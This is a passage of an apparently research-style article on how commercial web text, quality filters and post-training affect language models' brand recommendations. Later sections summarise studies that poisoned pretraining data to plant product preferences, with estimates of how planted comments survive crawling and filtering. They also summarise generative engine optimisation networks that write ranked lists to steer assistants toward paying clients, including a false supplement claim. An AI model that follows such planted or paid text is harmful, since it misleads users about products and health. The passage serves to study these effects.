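If shop pages made up 10% of the data and the filter removed 40% of them, compared with 28% of all pages, their share would fall to about 8%. So this filter probably makes the data less commercial for the web as a whole.

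In some of the most heavily filtered groups, Lucy and colleagues found that pages with low scores on the English-language filters listed product names and specifications. Health may be different, because people who sell a service usually describe it in full sentences. Gopher's rules removed 16% of pages from the sites of counsellors and hypnotherapists and 17% from those of psychotherapists, which were among the lowest rates for individuals' sites. Many of these sites presumably exist to attract clients. On a subject like anxiety, the rules may therefore keep most of the text that sells therapy, though some of it is surely useful.

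Other filters treat the same groups differently. Lucy and colleagues also tested classifiers that compare pages with a reference text such as Wikipedia, and removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages. The classifier trained on Wikipedia removed 16% of the "insurance, care" pages, although Gopher's rules had been lenient with them. Using both filters would produce another mixture, but the researchers tested each filter only on its own.

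Advertising can also cause a filter to remove good pages. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a filter that blocks a whole site if the fraction of its pages that name a dating service exceeds 0.001, apparently one page in 1,000. It has a similar rule for banned expressions. If a health site's template put a dating advertisement on every page and the extractor left it in, the filter would remove all the site's articles. The developers chose strict limits to reduce harmful behaviour in the trained models, and they accept that the resulting blocklist includes many harmless websites.

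Filters also change how much text there is on each subject. These are the shares of tokens that Wettig and colleagues measured before and after two quality filters, in percent:

| Topic | Filtered set | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Finance and business, including personal finance | 7.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Social life, including relationships | 4.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
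| Games, including gambling | 3.0 | 0.6 | 4.7 |
| Adult | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

FineWeb-Edu's filter removes nearly all adult pages, cuts the share of pages about social life by about three quarters, and cuts the share about games to a fifth of what it was. DCLM's filter slightly increases the share of adult pages, hardly changes the share about social life, and raises the share about games by half. FineWeb-Edu probably contains much less casino advertising as a result, but it may also contain fewer pages by people who have lost money gambling. The topic shares don't show which of the two the filter reduces more.

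## Whether models' brand recommendations come from commercial web text

Affiliate text repeats product names more than anything else, so brand recommendations are a good place to look for its effect. They are also easy to count. A researcher can ask a model to recommend a running shoe forty times and tally the brands. The source of a preference is harder to identify, because a model may have learned about a brand from affiliate product boxes, news articles, forum posts, encyclopaedias or the maker's own site.

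### One known brand among nine invented ones

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names that the models didn't recognise. All ten had the same rating, price, number of reviews and ingredient description. A model that ignored the names would recommend the real brand about 10% of the time. The models recommended it in all 670 valid trials, in both English and Chinese.

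This is strong evidence that models favor brands that appear in their training data, but it isn't evidence that advertising causes the preference. The experiment compares real brands with invented ones, which have no pages in the training data. Dermatologists' advice about CeraVe could therefore produce the same result as affiliate boxes.

The preference was also easy to overcome. In head-to-head comparisons, Chu and Hou estimate that an invented brand needed only a rating 0.075 stars higher or a price 7.3% lower to win half the time. When the invented product was clearly better, the models chose the real brand in only 1.7 to 4.6% of trials. Across 14,395 trials, product details such as ratings and prices explained 82.4% of the variation in rankings, and the brand explained 1.2%. The brand's share depends on how large the researchers made the differences in quality. People who ask an assistant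 for a sleep aid rarely supply star ratings, so the brand name may matter much more in ordinary use.

Sales text in the prompt changed the models' choices. Adding authoritative claims, including made-up clinical evidence, to an invented brand's description raised its win rate from about 4% to 73%, while claims that stock was running out raised it to only 12%. This effect could do harm if the product were a medicine. But the models read the claims while answering, so the result doesn't show what they would learn from such text in training.

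In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) ran a similar test with complete product pages. They had four models rank five pages from brands sold in Italy, and changed only the names on one page. On average, that page ranked 0.44 places higher under its real brand than under an invented one (3.21 versus 3.65). When the page carried the same invented product name in both cases, even a less popular real brand ranked 0.19 places above an invented brand.

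Replacing the less popular brand with a more popular one made no significant difference (0.05 places). If the amount of text about a brand determined its rank, the more popular brand should have done better. When the models have a full page to read, their rankings seem to depend mainly on whether the brand's name is familiar. Repeating a familiar name in thousands more product boxes might therefore do little to raise its rank, although 24 questions are too few to rule out a small effect.

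### Open questions without a product list

Popularity matters more when the model has to come up with the names itself. Monaco and colleagues also put 80 shopping questions to three assistants. With web search off, a brand searched for ten times as often on Google appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred. That difference is sizeable because brands in the least popular fifth appeared in fewer than one answer per hundred.

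Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, asked six models, without web search, to recommend five kinds of product, such as cordless drills and hiking jackets. They repeated each request 40 times per model. Some large brands never appeared, including Craftsman for drills and L.L.Bean for jackets. Across 82 brands, Google search interest was the best predictor of how prominently the models recommended a brand, followed by the amount of online conversation about it. Advertising spending added almost nothing to the prediction once the researchers accounted for the other measures.

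So the models don't simply favour the biggest advertisers. But a brand's advertising budget is a poor measure of how much affiliate text mentions it, because other publishers write that text to earn commissions. Search interest could be a proxy for the amount of affiliate text, since affiliate publishers choose their subjects partly by what people search for. Malthouse and colleagues make no causal claim and don't count affiliate pages.

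Their follow-up test is more suggestive. They described a shopper's needs in detail, and then tried prompts with language from the brands' own marketing:

| Prompt | Lists with Craftsman | Lists with L.L.Bean |
|---|---|---|
| Product type only | 0% | 0% |
| Detailed description of a shopper's needs | 35.4% | 5.4% |
| Language from the brand's marketing | 81.3% | 88.5% |

The models had clearly learned about both brands, but they rarely mentioned L.L.Bean unless the prompt resembled its advertising. This is consistent with a model associating a product more with the sales text around it than with the subject. It doesn't prove that the models learned this association from advertisements, because marketing language also describes a product more precisely, and independent reviewers often repeat it.

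Two smaller audits also suggest that models recommend brands from memory. In *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), ChatGPT gave 40 answers without citing any page. It mentioned one competitor in 30 of them, another in 28, and the smaller brand under study in none. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, Żatuchin (2026) found that two models without search agreed with each other on the most-mentioned brand more often than either agreed with a system that searches the web. Neither study examined training data.

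### Naming a brand and recommending one

Models often recommend a different brand from the one they name first. In October 2026, Parikh asked 102 models four kinds of question about brands in 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers. In the first three, the model had to name, choose, or recommend a brand. In the fourth, it gave a recommendation and then answered "Which one would you pick?"

| Question | Categories (out of 42) where the models' most common answer differs from the brand they name | Answers that match the brand the same model usually names |
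|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 0 | 89% |
| Choose a brand | 6 | 73% |
| Recommend a brand | 16 | 57% |
| Recommend some, then pick one | 26 | 31% |

The models named Nike for running shoes but picked Brooks. Their picks also differed from the brands they named for browsers (Firefox instead of Chrome), airlines (Singapore Airlines instead of Delta) and messaging apps (Signal instead of WhatsApp). The named brands were mostly market leaders, while many of the picks were smaller brands with a specialist following. The brand a model usually named appeared in 83% of its recommendation lists but was its final pick only 31% of the time.

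How often each brand appears on the web might explain why models name Nike, but it can't easily explain why they recommend Brooks. To find out when in training the change occurs, Parikh used open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage.

The base models already distinguished to some extent between recommending a brand and naming a well-known one. When the text began "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", the base model of Tulu 3 continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples. After "A well-known web browser is", it continued with Chrome in 10. Of the 16 categories where the recommended brand differed from the named one, phrasing the text as advice raised the recommended brand's share in 7 to 10, depending on the base model, and lowered it in at most one.

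Later training then changed how often the model favoured the commonly picked brand over the commonly named one. Developers first train a base model on example answers, then usually on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Parikh gave the model from each stage a list of three brands that included both. The percentages show how often the model favoured the picked brand over the named one, judged by the probabilities it gave them and averaged over the 26 categories.

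| Model | Base model | After example answers | Change after training on preferred answers (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points (6 to 16) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points (7 to 25) |

The preferred answers contained almost no brand recommendations that the models could have learned this from. In 260,000 pairs used for OLMo 3, Parikh found only three preferred answers and one rejected answer that named the picked brand first in response to a relevant request. The same training stage also changed choices unrelated to brands. When OLMo 3 7B was asked to choose a sauce, pesto's share rose from 5% in the base model to 27% after training on example answers and 67% after training on preferred ones, while ketchup's fell from 72% to 6%.

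Parikh suspects that the brand preferences come from the models that judge which answers are better. GPT-4o rated the answers for Tulu 3, and training on those ratings moved Tulu's recommendations 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends (90% interval 2 to 14). The test used a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers, so it only approximates the earlier version's preferences.

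Pretraining gives a model the brands it can recommend and makes some of them more likely to appear in its advice, but later training can change which one it recommends. If an assistant recommends Brooks, part of the reason may be a judge model used in that later training. The judge also learned from web text, so commercial pages could affect the assistant indirectly even if its developers had filtered them out of its own training data. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

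The advice phrasing doesn't identify the source of the candidates either, because "I recommend" appears in forum posts and independent reviews as well as affiliate boxes. Firefox, Signal and DuckDuckGo are free, so websites have little to gain from promoting them, and ordinary enthusiasm is a more likely explanation. For running shoes, paid reviews are a plausible source.

Another limit is that all three sets of models come from one laboratory and share much of their training recipe. When Parikh sampled OLMo 3 7B's picks from its own recommendation lists instead of reading its probabilities, the picks didn't change until a later stage of reinforcement learning. The questions were also short and impersonal, and the 26 categories include banks and credit cards but no medicines or supplements.

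### Searching the training data for the source pages

OLMo's training data is public, so researchers could look for the pages its brand recommendations may come from. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its full training data. Researchers could collect the sentences in the data that recommend Brooks or Nike and sort their pages into affiliate sites, shops, forums and news. They would often have to check the links in the crawl's HTML to identify the affiliate pages.

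If Brooks led Nike in advice on affiliate pages but not in forums, affiliate text would be the more likely source of the base model's preference for Brooks. If Brooks led in both, the search couldn't show which source produced the preference. If affiliate pages mostly recommended Nike, they would be unlikely to explain it. A pattern across many categories would be more convincing than a single case, but it would still be a correlation.

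No one appears to have published a search of this kind for product brands. Parikh searched only the data used after pretraining. Khan, Amani and colleagues came closest in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), which studied news outlets instead of products. They asked models to choose between articles with the same content but different outlets' names, and found strong preferences, especially in larger models. They then counted how often each outlet's name appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten widely used pretraining datasets.

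The counts didn't explain the preferences. Fox News ranked low despite high counts, while CNN and the BBC ranked high despite low ones. The counts included criticism as well as praise, and the datasets may differ from the models' actual training data, which the developers of the twelve models haven't published in full. Later training could also have changed the rankings. Khan and colleagues found markedly different preferences in two assistants built from the same Llama base model.

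Another approach uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change without a particular document in its training data. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested this method by training one model with documents that had a chosen property and another without them. The documents the method flagged were relevant on average but didn't always have the property. A page flagged as influential for a Brooks recommendation might therefore discuss running shoes without recommending Brooks.

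### Preferences that researchers planted

Text in pretraining data can create a product preference. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They replaced 0.1% of the tokens with invented conversations, some of which always favoured one product over another, such as HP printers over Epson printers. The effect was still measurable after further training on example answers and preferred answers.

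In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used text that looks more like ordinary web comments. They wrote passages favouring one company in each of three pairs, such as Boeing and Airbus, and made them 0.001% to 0.1% of the training tokens. Base models shifted towards the favoured company. Training on example answers then removed much of the shift, especially in larger models. About 40% remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in one with 709 million.

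Both experiments used text that was far more consistent than what is on the web. Real affiliate sites recommend competing products, and 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token training set is 15 billion tokens, all of which would have to favour the same company. The effect also faded in larger models, so a preference in a base model may not reach the finished assistant at full strength.

Graf and colleagues also estimated how often third-party text gets into training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of Common Crawl pages. About 72% of the comments they inserted into stored copies of those pages survived extraction, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters. A planted comment could therefore get into the training data from about 0.13% of all crawled pages:

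0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

Advertisements from automated networks didn't get through, because their text, like the casino link on the invented health site, wasn't in the crawled page.

### Recommendation lists written for AI systems

Some companies now write commercial text specifically to influence AI answers, a practice called generative engine optimisation. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced one such operation in China. They paid a vendor to publish two articles about a fictitious company, then used the accounts that posted them to find other clients and accounts. They analysed 1,985 accounts on three publishing platforms and classified 466,357 of their articles as paid promotion.

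Ranked lists with the client at the top became the preferred format. In the main group of accounts on the platform Bilibili, they grew from 16% of promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025. One template for a top-ten list of anti-wrinkle products appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. These accounts have few followers (a median of nine on Bilibili), so they depend on search engines and AI assistants to find their articles.

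Most of the clients sell ordinary goods and services, but some of these are in sensitive areas such as health and finance. Among the articles for lesser-known clients, 17% promoted health products and 14% promoted financial services. An assistant cited one page that ranked a quercetin supplement first and claimed its "lung-clearing effect" was 87% ahead of its rivals.

Tang and colleagues then asked nine assistants with web search the kinds of questions the articles were written to answer. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the retrievable pages that the assistants cited. Counting every page that mentions the client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. In a second set of questions, answers from eight of the assistants mentioned the clients 52% of the time and the leading brands in the same categories 68% of the time.

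These figures don't show how many recommendations the articles caused, since some clients have a reputation apart from them. Clients that published more weren't mentioned more often. The pages an assistant cited were a better predictor of whether it mentioned a client. In the first set of questions, answers mentioned the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page mentioned it, and 15% of the time otherwise. Answers could also include information that hurt a client. Of 25 answers about a stock-advice company's reliability, 19 mentioned that regulators had penalised it.

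Other evidence shows that such articles can work through search alone. In March 2026, a Chinese consumer-rights programme showed a vendor getting major assistants to recommend a nonexistent product within days. No developer could have trained a new model on those articles and released it that quickly. The version of GPT-4o mini that Tang and colleagues used for the second set of questions dates from July 2024, so its training data can't include the lists published in 2025 and 2026. It still mentioned the clients in 43% of answers with search on.

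The researchers tested only assistants that could search, so it is unknown whether the lists also affect models through training. The articles would have to be crawled and pass the filters. Duplicate removal should catch some of them, but the operation varies its wording. For one bicycle brand, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles under 716 different titles. If enough of these articles remained in the training data, a later model could learn to link the brand with road bikes and recommend it without searching.

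Assistants that can search the web don't always do so. In a spot check by Parikh, Claude Opus 5.5 had search available but answered from memory in all 42 categories. Training still influences recommendations when search is on. Monaco and colleagues found that popular brands had the same advantage with search on as with it off. Of the brands GPT-5.5 mentioned when answering travel questions, 45% of those in the most popular fifth were already in its first search query, before it had seen any results, compared with 7% of those in the least popular fifth.
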